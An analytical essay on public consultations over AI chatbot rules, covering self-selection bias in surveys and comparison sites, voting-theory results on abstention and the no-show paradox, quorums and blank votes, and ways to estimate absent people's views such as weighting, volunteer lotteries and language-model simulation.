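Researchers can calculate the correlation after an election, because the vote count gives the true figure. For the 2016 US presidential election, *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) estimates that answers from 2.3 million potential voters would have measured Trump's vote share no better than a random sample of about 400 people who all responded truthfully.

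Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 with the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American adults. Its organizers select people from an online panel to match the adult population in traits such as gender and race, much as Anthropic's 2023 sample matched the country in age and income. Matching did not remove the bias. Before any weighting, the estimates of Trump's share in each state were typically off by 13 points, and the estimate from 4,222 respondents in Texas was about as accurate as one from a random sample of 19. These figures somewhat overstate the bias because they compare all respondents, including people who didn't vote, with the election result. But when Chooi counted only confirmed voters, the typical error was still 12 points.

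### Vaccine surveys with a known answer

Researchers could also check surveys against official records of Covid vaccination. In early 2021, several surveys asked Americans whether they had received a first dose, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses given. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's count in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*.

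| Survey | Typical size | How it found people | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to households | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by mail, with tablets for people who had no internet | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's quarter of a million weekly responses gave a less accurate estimate than a random sample of ten people would, yet the survey's margin of error was too small to see on a graph. The Axios-Ipsos margins were much wider and included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

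Who responded explains part of the error. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and their share of the Facebook survey was nearly 20 percentage points too low. The survey's organizers did not correct for education or race. The Census Bureau corrected for both, but its survey still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Within each education group, the people who answered were probably more likely to be vaccinated than those who didn't. To roughly imitate Facebook's method, Bradley and colleagues adjusted one Axios-Ipsos wave for age and gender alone. This added only about one point to the error, so careful recruitment seems to have mattered more than the adjustments.

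Small surveys are not automatically better. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure. Reporting delays made the official figure imperfect, but the researchers found that even a 10% error in it would not explain the large surveys' errors.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply defending the Facebook survey, argues that the survey's designers needed a large sample to spot local trends quickly, such as a sudden rise in symptoms, and that the correlation in Meng's formula doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The point about purpose is fair, but the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, because its error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. It did better at ranking the states, at least by May, when its order agreed fairly well with the CDC's. A large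 volunteer vote on AI rules might likewise identify the more popular of two rules while overstating support for both, if supporters of each were about equally keen to take part.

### Do AI users want something different?

There is no official record of how people want a chatbot to behave, so nobody can calculate the error in an AI consultation as Bradley and colleagues did for vaccines. The nearest substitute is a survey of both people who use AI and people who don't. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one from June and July 2026, with 1,320 US adults from a panel based on random sampling. In the month before the survey, 21% had not used AI, while 34% were heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day.

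The table shows what the survey would have found if it had left people out. The third column combines light and heavy users in proportion to their numbers.

| Answer | All adults | Only AI users | Only heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 39% | 35% | 29% |
| AI's impact on education will be positive | 29% | 32% | 44% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 67% | 63% |
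| AI's impact on personal privacy will be negative | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Among non-users, 54% expected AI's overall impact to be negative, compared with about 35% of users. But non-users are a fifth of adults, so leaving them out moves the result by only 4 points. A survey of heavy users alone would leave out two-thirds of the public. It would overstate optimism about education by 15 points but would not change the result on privacy. The gap on regulation is small and could be due to chance, since only 483 respondents were heavy users.

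Anthropic's 2023 vote admitted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, so its participants probably fell between the last two columns. This suggests a bias, which would affect rules that depend on trust in AI more than rules about privacy.

In other 2026 surveys, too, daily users differed from the public on some questions but not others. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% of all adults. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* asked whether Congress or the heads of AI companies should govern the technology. The public leaned toward Congress, with 40% unsure, but daily users preferred the company heads by 44% to 34%. If a company asked only its regular customers who should write the rules,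 they might therefore choose the company.

YouGov (2026) asked whether AI companies should be able to restrict how the US military uses their tools, which is closer to a question about how AI should behave. Among people who expected AI to harm society, 52% sided with the companies and 18% with the military. Those who expected benefits were divided, with 40% for the companies and 45% for the military. If non-users are more pessimistic about AI, as the Annenberg survey found, leaving them out could lower measured support for such restrictions. This is only indirect evidence, because pessimistic non-users may hold different views from users who are just as pessimistic.

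The non-users in all these surveys agreed to answer questions about AI, so a small gap between users and non-users doesn't show that protesters would have answered like everyone else.

### Preferences between replies

People also disagree about what a good reply looks like. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in five countries which of four replies to everyday requests they preferred. Some replies reflected religious and traditional values, for example, and others more secular ones. The samples matched each country's population in age, gender, education and region, and preferences varied widely within every country. The spread of opinion, σ in Meng's formula, is therefore large enough that a biased group of volunteers could distort the result. The study did not test whether volunteers would have chosen differently from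 these samples.

The missing people might shift the result if they differ in age from those who take part. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid 23,404 people in the US and UK to talk to two unnamed models at once and choose between them. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, about twice the difference for ethnicity or politics. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Older people are also less likely to use AI. YouGov found that 52% of Americans aged 65 or over had tried it, compared with 73% of those under 30. A site that relied on its users' votes could easily give too much weight to younger people's tastes.

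The French government runs a site of this kind, called compar:IA. Visitors type any request they like, read replies from two unnamed models and can vote for the better one. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. The team publishes the data, partly for developers to train models on, and uses the votes to rank models. They warn that self-selection affects the ranking, which they call "indicative rather than definitive".

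The site pays nobody and requires no account. Termignon and colleagues take the lack of rewards as a sign of "spontaneous public engagement". But unpaid exercises tend to draw enthusiasts, and some of the site's voters are not really volunteers. Schools and universities use the site widely, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through Pix, a national platform for digital skills. Pupils who vote because a lesson requires it are no more representative of France than enthusiasts are.

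Without accounts, the team can't check whether its voters resemble the population or whether one person has voted many times. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes the same problem in data from Arena, the comparison site whose software compar:IA first used. The mix of voters could affect the result even when two models give equally good advice. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyzed about 137,000 compar:IA votes, suggests that people may respond to presentation as well as substance. If students like bulleted lists more than retired people do, models that produce them will do better on a site full of students.

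Suppose each of the 250,000 votes came from a different person, out of roughly 50 million French adults, and the correlation between voting and preferring a particular model was 0.005. The result would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 200 people. The real correlation could be much larger or close to zero, and it probably varies from one pair of models to the next. To measure it, researchers would have to show the same pairs of replies to a random sample of French adults, including those who never use a chatbot.

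## What does voting theory say about abstaining?

When an organizer averages opinions, each new participant pulls the result toward their own view. But under some rules that pick a winner from several options, people can get a worse result by voting than by staying home.

Suppose an organizer asks how a chatbot should handle a risky request. It could refuse (A), answer with a warning (B) or answer in full (C). Participants rank the three options, and the organizer counts the rankings by *instant-runoff voting*, known in the United States as ranked-choice voting. The option with the fewest first choices drops out, each of its ballots moves to that participant's next choice, and this repeats until one option has a majority.

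| | 90 voters | After 10 more join |
|---|---|---|
| Rank A, B, C | 25 | 35 |
| Rank B, C, A | 30 | 30 |
| Rank C, B, A | 35 | 35 |
| Drops out first | A | B |
| Final round | B beats C, 55 to 35 | C beats A, 65 to 35 |

With 90 voters, A (the chatbot refuses) is eliminated and its supporters' votes move to B (it gives a warning), which wins. If ten more people vote, all ranking A first, B second and C (it answers in full) last, their votes keep A in the race. B is eliminated instead, its supporters' votes move to C, and C wins. By voting, the ten get the outcome they like least, when abstaining would have given them their second choice. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams described cases of this kind in *Paradoxes of Preferential Voting* (1983) and called them the *no-show paradox*.

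Any number of newcomers from 6 to 39 would have had the same effect, while 41 or more would have made A the winner. So an organizer who notices that cautious people are underrepresented and recruits a few more could leave them worse off, even though recruiting many more would help them.

*A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) describes a real case in which some voters would have got a result they preferred by staying home. Nick Begich, a Republican, had the fewest first choices and was eliminated. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, then beat the other Republican, Sarah Palin, by 91,266 votes to 86,026. If 6,000 of the people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed home, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola. By voting, these people helped elect the candidate they liked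 least. They could hardly have known this, because Begich would have won only if between 5,164 and 8,407 of them had stayed home.

Graham-Squire and McCune knew of no earlier case in an American ranked-choice election. But those elections rarely have many strong candidates, and a consultation might offer ten versions of a rule, from very strict to very permissive. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin, 2026) studied instant runoff, also called single transferable vote, when opinions lie along a single line like this. The risk rose substantially with the number of options, and voters at the two ends of the line were the most likely to gain by abstaining. In an AI consultation, those would be the people with the strictest and the most permissive views.

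### Rules under which voting never backfires

The *participation axiom* requires that no voter gets a better result by staying away than by voting sincerely. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, write it as

f(R) ≽ᵢ f(R − i)

Here R is the full set of ballots, R − i is the same set without voter i's ballot, and f gives the winner. The symbol ≽ᵢ means "at least as good, according to voter i".

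Instant runoff fails this test. An obvious alternative is to choose the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, known as the *Condorcet winner*. In the chatbot example that is B, which beats both A and C by 65 to 35 after the newcomers join. A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one is called *Condorcet-consistent*. (Sometimes there is none, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.)

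Unfortunately, the two requirements conflict. In *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, Moulin (1988) proved a theorem in two parts:

- With three options or fewer, some voting rules satisfy both participation and Condorcet consistency.
- With four options or more and at least 25 potential voters, no voting rule satisfies both.

The theorem covers rules that produce a single winner for every possible set of voters, where each voter ranks all the options without ties. Brandt and colleagues used a computer search to lower the number of voters needed for the theorem from 25 to 12. They also constructed a rule that satisfies both requirements for four options and up to 11 voters, so 12 is the smallest number possible.

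One of the shorter proofs shows where the conflict comes from, using *maximin*, a Condorcet-consistent rule that picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. The proof starts with six ballots ranking options a, b, c and d. If a seventh voter joins who ranks them a, b, c, d, then c wins. If the seventh voter instead ranks them d, c, b, a, then b wins. If a or b would have won with only the original six ballots, the first newcomer would have done better to stay home, because they prefer both to c. If c or d would have won, the second newcomer would have done better to stay home, because they prefer both to b. One of the two newcomers is therefore better off abstaining, however ties are broken in the six-ballot election.

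*Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* gives a stronger version of the no-show paradox for ballots that allow ties. Its main result is that, with four or more candidates, every Condorcet-consistent rule sometimes makes a candidate lose because an extra voter ranked them first, and sometimes makes a candidate win because an extra voter ranked them last.

Rules that award points do satisfy participation. They include plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins, and the *Borda count*, which with three options gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Suppose B wins without your ballot and C wins with it. Your ballot must have given C more points than B, so you ranked C higher and are better off for having voted. In the chatbot example, B wins the Borda count with 120 points to C's 100 and A's 50, and the ten newcomers increase B's lead.

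Points also have a drawback. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) notes that some standard ways of training chatbots on human preferences implicitly use the Borda count, a points system in which adding a near-copy of an option can change which option wins. This matters for chatbots because their replies are often near-copies of each other.

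An organizer can avoid the conflict in one common situation, when opinions lie along a line. Mohsin proved that if they do, in either of two standard senses, no group of voters can gain by abstaining under a Condorcet-consistent rule. If people who prefer option b to the winner, a, stay home, a's lead over b only grows. A Condorcet-consistent rule is therefore a better choice than instant runoff for a question whose answers run from strict to permissive. But views on AI rules may not fit on a line. Someone might want a chatbot to be strict about medical advice and relaxed about violent fiction, while someone else wants the reverse.

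### Choosing a list of statements

A public constitution needs a list of principles rather than a single winner. Suppose that participants mark the statements they approve and the organizer chooses ten. Bullinger, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Participation Incentives in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, assume that people want as many of their approved statements on the list as possible. They prove that under every rule that scores whole lists, people can't get a better result by abstaining, even as a group.

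One such rule is *proportional approval voting*. Each voter gives a list one point for the first statement on it that they approve, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. The list with the most points wins. The shrinking points stop a majority from filling the whole list. Finding the highest-scoring list can take a computer a long time when there are many statements, so organizers may prefer a shortcut that adds one statement at a time.

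Bullinger and colleagues showed that the participation guarantee fails for the step-by-step shortcut to proportional approval voting and for two other popular methods, sequential Phragmén and the method of equal shares. The method of equal shares divides the places on the list equally among the voters, and supporters of a statement pool their shares to get it a place.

The failure can be severe. On a list of ten, a voter might get one statement they approve by voting and nine by abstaining. In the proof, the voter's ballot ties one of their approved statements with a rival for first place. If the approved statement is chosen first, the method counts its supporters as partly satisfied and gives the remaining places to statements they don't approve. Without the ballot, the rival is chosen first and other statements the voter approves fill the rest of the list.

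Voting is less risky for people who would get nothing they approve of. They can never gain by abstaining under the step-by-step version of proportional approval voting or under sequential Phragmén, though they sometimes can under the method of equal shares.

The scoring in Polis, the platform used for Anthropic's 2023 vote, passes the same test as long as the opinion groups stay fixed. Agreeing with a statement always raises its score and disagreeing lowers it, so a new voter can't push their own favorites off the list. But the software recalculates the groups as people vote, so a new voter could shift the boundary between two groups and lower the score of a statement they support.

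### Do people abstain for tactical reasons?

To gain from the no-show paradox, a person must know roughly how everyone else will vote. Bullinger and colleagues proved that, even with this knowledge, working out whether to stay home is *NP-hard* for the step-by-step methods, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. So the paradox is a reason to choose one voting rule over another, but a poor explanation for why people ignore a survey about chatbots.

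Tactics become more plausible when people vote in turn and can see the earlier votes. *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions* (Desmedt and Elkind, 2018) analyzes voters who know each other's preferences and for whom voting takes a little effort. With two candidates, the majority's favorite always wins. With three or more, a voter may try to influence later voters by abstaining or even by voting for the candidate they like least. An organizer can remove this temptation by hiding the running totals until the end.

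Desmedt and Elkind also found that when voting is simultaneous, a stable result with a single outright winner requires every voter to rank that winner first, and only one of them votes. Low turnout can therefore accompany complete agreement, although turnout is unlikely to fall to one voter in practice.

People can also leave part of a ballot blank. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* describes a "truncation paradox", in which voters get a result they prefer by ranking fewer candidates, and treats not voting at all as its most extreme form.

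### When staying home improves the result

A vote counts the same whether the voter cares a lot or hardly at all. If people who hardly care abstain, the result may suit the whole population better.

*On the Distortion Value of Elections with Abstention* (Ghodsi, Latifian and Seddighin, 2020) illustrates this with two candidates, who could also be two rules for a chatbot. Rule L is at 0 on a line and rule R is at 1. Each person also has a place on the line, and their dissatisfaction with a rule is their distance from it. Of 100 people, 49 are at 0 and want exactly rule L. The other 51 are just past the middle, say at 0.51, and slightly prefer R.

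If everyone votes, R wins by 51 to 49. Total dissatisfaction with R is 49 × 1 + 51 × 0.49, or about 74. With L it would have been 51 × 0.51, or about 26, so the winner is nearly three times as bad as the loser by this measure. A voting rule's *distortion* is the worst such ratio it can produce. With full turnout, no voting rule that doesn't use chance has a distortion below 3.

Ghodsi and colleagues then let people abstain. In the main version of their model,

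chance of voting = (difference between the two distances) / (sum of the two distances)

Someone at 0 is at distances 0 and 1 from the two options and always votes, while someone at 0.51 is at distances 0.51 and 0.49 and votes only 2% of the time. About one of the 51 moderates therefore votes, and L wins by 49 to 1. The researchers proved that in this version, the option with the most expected votes is never more than 1.522 times as bad as the better one.

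The guarantee still allows a poor result, because the formula also keeps people home when they are far from both options. Suppose 30 people are at 0 and 70 are at 1.7, well beyond R. The 70 are 1.7 from L and 0.7 from R, so each votes about 42% of the time and R can expect 29 votes. L gets 30 and is narrowly ahead, although 70% of people prefer R. Total dissatisfaction is 119 with L and would have been 79 with R. The choice between L and R matters as much to the people who stay home as to those who always vote, but neither rule is close to what they want.

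These totals assume that a given distance bothers everyone equally. Someone who rejects comparing how much different people are bothered could reasonably let the 51 people outvote the 49. The model also ignores how hard it is to take part, so it can't account for someone who cares a lot but abstains because they work evenings.

### Leaving the choice to better-informed people

Some people abstain because they think others know more. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1996) that this can be rational even when voting takes no time or effort and the person leans toward one side.

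Suppose two people must decide whether a chatbot should add warnings to risky answers. Both want warnings only if they prevent accidents. One is an expert who knows whether they do, and the other thinks there is a 60% chance that they do. A coin toss settles a tie. If the second person votes for warnings, the pair choose correctly whenever warnings work (60% of the time) and half the time when they don't (another 20%), for a total of 80%. If the second person abstains, the expert decides and the choice is always correct.

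In a larger electorate, a single vote matters only when the others are almost tied. If a poorly informed person's vote decides the result, it may well cancel the vote of someone better informed. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model also includes partisans, who vote the same way whatever the facts. Some uninformed people should then vote to offset the partisans, while the rest abstain. In a large election that follows this pattern, the result is almost certain to be the one that fully informed voters would have chosen. Laboratory experiments by Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010) broadly supported the theory.

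The argument depends on informed and uninformed voters having the same goals. If the expert works for the company and mainly wants the chatbot to refuse less often, a person who abstains leaves the choice to someone who wants something else. People can sensibly defer to experts on whether warnings prevent accidents, but they have much less reason to defer on how many accidents to accept in exchange for a more useful chatbot. Consultations about AI rules often combine both kinds of question in one statement.

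A participant who passes because others know better is happy to let them decide. The natural choice for an organizer is then to leave the pass out of the total, but Polis counts it against the statement.

### Boycotts when the rules require a minimum turnout

Some referendums count only if turnout reaches a minimum, called a *quorum*, which gives opponents of a proposal a strong reason to stay home. Suppose at least 50 of 100 voters must take part, and 40 favor a proposal, 30 oppose it, and 30 don't care and won't vote. If the opponents vote, turnout is 70 and the proposal passes by 40 to 30. If they stay home, turnout is 40 and the proposal fails, which makes this a no-show paradox with only two options.

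In July 2012, Romania held a referendum on whether to remove President Traian Băsescu, whom parliament had suspended. The result was valid only if more than half of the 18.3 million registered voters took part, and Băsescu urged his supporters to boycott it. About 8.5 million people voted, or 46%, with some 7.4 million for removing him and 0.9 million against. The Constitutional Court declared the referendum invalid, and he returned to office. If another 700,000 of his supporters had voted for him, turnout would have met the quorum and he would have lost by 7.4 million votes to about 1.6 million.

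Besides Băsescu's supporters, the absent majority included people who didn't care and people who couldn't get to a polling station, and his opponents complained that the register still listed many people who had died or emigrated. Under a quorum, all of them count the same as boycotters. A quorum also weakens the secret ballot, since neighbors can guess how someone voted by seeing them go to the polls.

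A quorum of "yes" votes is better than a turnout quorum. If a proposal needs a majority and also "yes" votes from, say, 30% of all registered voters, opponents gain nothing by staying home, because their "no" votes don't count toward the 30%.

A quorum can also work against the people who object. Facebook once promised to treat users' votes on its policies as binding if more than 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, it asked them about changes that would end this voting system. About 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the changes, but the quorum was roughly 300 million, so Facebook went ahead. The effect of a quorum depends on what happens if a vote falls short. Low turnout kept things as they were in Romania, but it left Facebook free to do what it wanted.

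The government's consultation had no quorum, so the Canadian groups that boycotted it could not stop the strategy by staying away. If an AI company promised to act on a public vote only above a certain turnout, objectors could block the result by staying away, or the company could use low turnout as an excuse to ignore the vote.

### Blank votes and "none of these"

A person who casts a blank ballot gives clearer evidence than one who stays home, because the ballot shows that they knew about the vote, could take part and didn't choose any of the options. It doesn't show why, and they may have found all the options unacceptable, found them all equally good or come to vote on another question. Ticking a box marked "none of these is acceptable" rules out most explanations other than rejection.

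The effect of voting for "none" depends on whether "none" can win. In Nevada it can't. "None of these candidates" came first in the state's 2014 Democratic primary for governor with 30% of the vote, but the nomination went to the runner-up, who had 25%. In Colombia, if blank votes win a majority, the election must be held again with new candidates. This happened in the city of Bello in 2011, after most voters cast blank ballots in a mayoral election with one candidate. The Colombian rule lets objectors reject the candidates without boycotting the election.

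Similarly, if most participants in a ranking task marked all four replies to a prompt as unacceptable, an AI company could discard that ranking and write new replies. Training on the ranking would only teach the model which unacceptable reply people disliked least.

Blank ballots can also affect the count in ways voters don't expect. They add nothing to any option under a points rule, but under equal shares they make it harder for everyone else to win a place. With 100 voters and ten places, each voter's share is a tenth of a place, so a statement needs ten supporters to win one. If 20 more people hand in blank ballots, each share shrinks to a twelfth and a statement needs 12 supporters. If those 20 people had stayed home, it would still need ten. Bullinger and colleagues require each voter to approve at least one option, so their results don't cover blank-ballot protests.

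### Which options could still win?

An organizer who knows how many ballots are missing can ask which options could still win. An option is a *possible winner* if some set of missing ballots would make it win, and a *necessary winner* if it would win whatever the missing ballots contained. In the chatbot example, with the original 90 ballots counted by instant runoff, the options that could still win depend on how many ballots are missing.

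| Absent voters | Options that could win |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | B only, so B must win |
| 6 to 39 | B or C |
| 41 or more | A, B or C |

With exactly 5 or 40 absent voters, the answer depends on how the organizer breaks ties. The ten cautious voters could have changed the winner from B to C, but they could not have made A win, however they filled in their ballots.

Han, Marian and Xia studied the general problem in *Determining Winners in Elections with Absent Votes* (2023), motivated by cases such as New York City's 2021 primary, which took a month to certify because of the many absentee ballots. For instant runoff and two Condorcet-consistent rules, they proved that determining whether a given option could still win is NP-hard in general, even if voters list only their top few choices. The problem can be solved efficiently when either the number of options or the number of absent voters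 is small and fixed. Most choices between versions of an AI rule would have few enough options.

The method works well for a panel of 1,000 in which 30 people haven't yet answered, but it provides very little information about a whole country, where more than 99% of people are absent and every option is a possible winner.

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) simulated lower turnout using ballots from City Idea, a 2023 vote in the Swiss town of Aarau on how to spend 50,000 francs. Residents had divided ten points among at least three of 33 projects, and the town had chosen the winners by the method of equal shares. They removed voters at random and counted the remaining ballots, repeating this 40 times for each level of turnout. With 80% of voters removed, equal shares still kept 83.1% of the original winners on average.

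Everyone in the data had voted, and the simulated absentees were chosen from them at random, so the remaining 20% were a random sample of voters. The test therefore measures how well a smaller sample reproduces a larger one. Real absentees tend to differ from voters, and the simulation can't show how that difference would affect the result. For example, one of the Aarau projects was a gathering for people over 70. If the missing 80% had included nearly everyone over 70, that project could have lost most of its support under any voting rule.

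Equal shares did better than the usual method, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. With 75% of voters removed, an average of 2.27 projects joined or left the list of winners under equal shares, compared with 4.52 under the usual method. But equal shares picks more projects, many of them cheap ones that need little support and tend to stay on the list. Majumdar and colleagues therefore warn against a simple comparison, and the advantage of equal shares was much smaller when they compared equal numbers of winners.

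### What a protester may not accept

All these theorems assume a fixed set of options. Conitzer and colleagues point out that before anyone can apply a voting rule to AI, someone must decide what the options are and whose preferences should count. In the chatbot example, a person who thinks the company should not release the chatbot can rank A, B and C but wants none of them. The participation axiom guarantees only that voting won't give them a worse option from the organizer's list than abstaining would. Adding "none of these" helps if the organizer will act on it, but an AI company is unlikely to offer "shut down the product" as an option and commit to following the result.

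The theorems also assume that the vote has the authority to settle the question, and they evaluate abstention by its effect on the winner. Proof that voting would improve the result would not persuade a Mohawk citizen to vote if they reject Canada's authority to hold the election. Someone may likewise think that an AI company has no right to set rules for the public, with or without a poll. To address that objection, the company would have to share or give up control over the decision, not just count votes more fairly.

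## Can the views of absent people be estimated?

Voting theory starts from the ballots an organizer has, but most of the target population never sends one. Some organizers therefore try to estimate what the missing people would have said. Their methods range from simple arithmetic to language models that answer in an absent person's place, and all rely on assumptions about people who didn't answer.

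### Counting some participants more than others

Pollsters usually correct for a lopsided sample by *weighting*, which counts the answers of people from underrepresented groups more heavily. Suppose an organizer asks 10,000 randomly chosen adults whether a chatbot should follow a certain rule, and 1,000 answer. Older people make up 40% of adults but only 20% of those who answered.

| Age | Share of adults | Respondents | In favor | Weight |
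|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 60% | 800 | 560 (70%) | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| 55 and over | 40% | 200 | 80 (40%) | 40/20 = 2 |

Unweighted support is 64%. With the weights, each older respondent counts as two people and each younger one as three-quarters of a person, and support falls to 58%.

This calculation uses the answers of 200 older people to estimate the views of the 3,800 older people who didn't answer. It is correct only if, within each age group, the people who answered and those who didn't hold the same views on average. This is called the missing-at-random assumption. The name is misleading, because people don't have to be missing by chance. Older people can refuse far more often than younger ones, as long as refusing is unrelated to opinion of the rule among people of similar age.

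The next table shows what happens if that fails for older people but still holds for younger ones.

| Support among older people who didn't answer | True support among all adults | Unweighted figure (64%) | Weighted figure (58%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, the same as those who answered | 58% | 6 points too high | Correct |
| 10% | 47% | 17 points too high | 11 points too high |
| 80% | 73% | 9 points too low | 15 points too low |

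If only 10% of the older nonrespondents favor the rule, weighting makes the estimate more accurate but still shows a comfortable majority for a rule that most adults don't favor. If 80% of them favor it, weighting makes the estimate less accurate. The 1,000 answers can't show which is true.

Weighting on more traits makes the assumption easier to believe, especially if the traits are related to why people stay away. For an AI consultation, weighting by whether people use AI would probably help more than weighting by region. But the organizer needs a reliable figure for how many people have each trait, and no census counts people who think an AI company has no right to consult them.

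Large weights also make a result less stable. If only 20 of the 1,000 respondents had been 55 or over, each would have counted as 20 people, and one of them switching sides would have moved the national figure by two points.

Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Convenience Samples*, found that weighting did little to correct very lopsided samples from a survey of German voters. They trained statistical models on the students alone, then used the models to predict how a cross-section of everyone in the survey had voted in 2017. With one method, about 30% of the predicted votes would have had to move to another party to match the real ones, and weighting the students to resemble the whole sample reduced this only to 28%. With another method, weighting increased it from 35% to 41%. Students may differ from other Germans in ways that the survey didn't measure, such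 as who they spend time with.

### Correcting a lottery among volunteers

Organizers of citizens' assemblies have to fill seats with real people, so they can't count someone twice. They invite a random selection of the public, of whom 2% to 5% typically volunteer, and choose the members from those volunteers. Many use quotas for traits such as age and gender, but a panel can have the right number of women and of young people while including hardly any young women.

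Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, proposed giving better odds to the kinds of people who rarely volunteer. If q is a person's chance of volunteering when invited, then

chance of a seat once you have volunteered ∝ 1/q

Suppose an organizer with ten seats invites 1,000 graduates and 1,000 people without degrees, and 40 graduates (4%) and 10 non-graduates (1%) volunteer. The formula makes each non-graduate volunteer four times as likely as each graduate volunteer to get a seat, so a non-graduate volunteer has a 50% chance and a graduate volunteer has a 12.5% chance. Before anyone replied, everyone invited therefore had the same 0.5% chance of ending up on the panel (4% × 12.5% for graduates and 1% × 50% for non-graduates).

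In practice nobody knows q, because organizers learn nothing about the people who ignore the letter. Flanigan and colleagues estimated it for Climate Assembly UK, a national panel of 110 people that met in 2020. The organizers wrote to 30,000 households containing about 60,000 eligible people, of whom 1,715 (2.9%) volunteered. The researchers compared these volunteers with 1,915 people from a general survey of the British public. If graduates are more common among the volunteers than in the survey, graduates must be more willing than other people to volunteer.

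Their model calculates q, a person's chance of volunteering, by multiplying one probability for general willingness by one for each of six traits, including age, education and region. More educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more willing to volunteer. The least willing type among the volunteers had an estimated 0.78% chance of volunteering, so each volunteer of that type represented about 128 people who had received a letter, compared with 35 for the average volunteer.

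With these estimates, every group's expected number of seats was within one of its proportional share. The researchers also simulated a population of 60 million. Their method gave everyone a nearly equal chance of a seat, while the procedure then in use gave some people less than half the fair chance. The simulation assumed the estimated values of q were correct, so it tested the lottery but not the estimates.

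The method worked less well for opinions about the subject of the assembly. People who were "not at all concerned" about climate change should have had 6.5 of the 110 seats, but only four volunteered. Flanigan and colleagues left this trait out of their main analysis and said the organizers should have sent many more letters. An assembly on AI could easily have the same trouble recruiting people who dislike AI or are bored by it.

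Sending more letters would not help represent people who would never volunteer. The method assumes that everyone has some chance of volunteering, because if q is zero, 1/q is undefined and there is no volunteer to seat. The organizer may not notice when this assumption fails, because the model estimates q from traits. A rural woman of 60 who rejects the whole process gets the same q as other rural women of 60, and one of them takes the seat meant to represent her. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee anything to a person who is certain to decline.

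### Asking a language model

Researchers have also tried giving a language model details about a person, such as age, education and region, and asking how that person would answer. Some first *fine-tune* the model, which means they train it further on real people's answers.

Models are fairly good at predicting how groups differ. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, fine-tuned a model on more than 12 million published survey results for particular groups in about 40 countries. The model got the direction of group differences right 84% of the time on the kinds of opinion survey it had trained on, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. Two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, did equally well and were more accurate on new questions, which matters because questions about AI rules are often new. But predicting direction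 is an easy test, because a model can correctly predict that older people like a rule less than younger people do and still be 20 points out for both groups.

Individual choices are harder to predict. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from 267 volunteers in Brazil, who made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programs in the 2022 presidential election. Fine-tuned on the choices of half the volunteers, the best model predicted 77% of the other half's choices, and three others predicted about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also usually did better than assuming that everyone prefers the policies of the candidate on their own political side.

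Adding predictions also improved the estimate of the whole group's views. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with all 267. Adding predicted choices for about 50 more people raised the figure to around 75%. But those 13 people were chosen at random, whereas an organizer whose critics have stayed away has a sample that depends partly on people's opinions.

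All six models in the Brazilian study were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. Less educated people were also less likely to volunteer for the British climate assembly, so models may be least accurate for some of the people whose views an organizer most needs to estimate. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes what appears to be the same study and says the models were more accurate for younger people, but that was true of only three of the six, and the difference was slight. An earlier test, *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024), found that GPT-3.5 was notably worse at simulating voters aged 18 to 30 than older ones. An organizer therefore can't assume that a model will be less accurate for the same groups from one exercise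 to the next.

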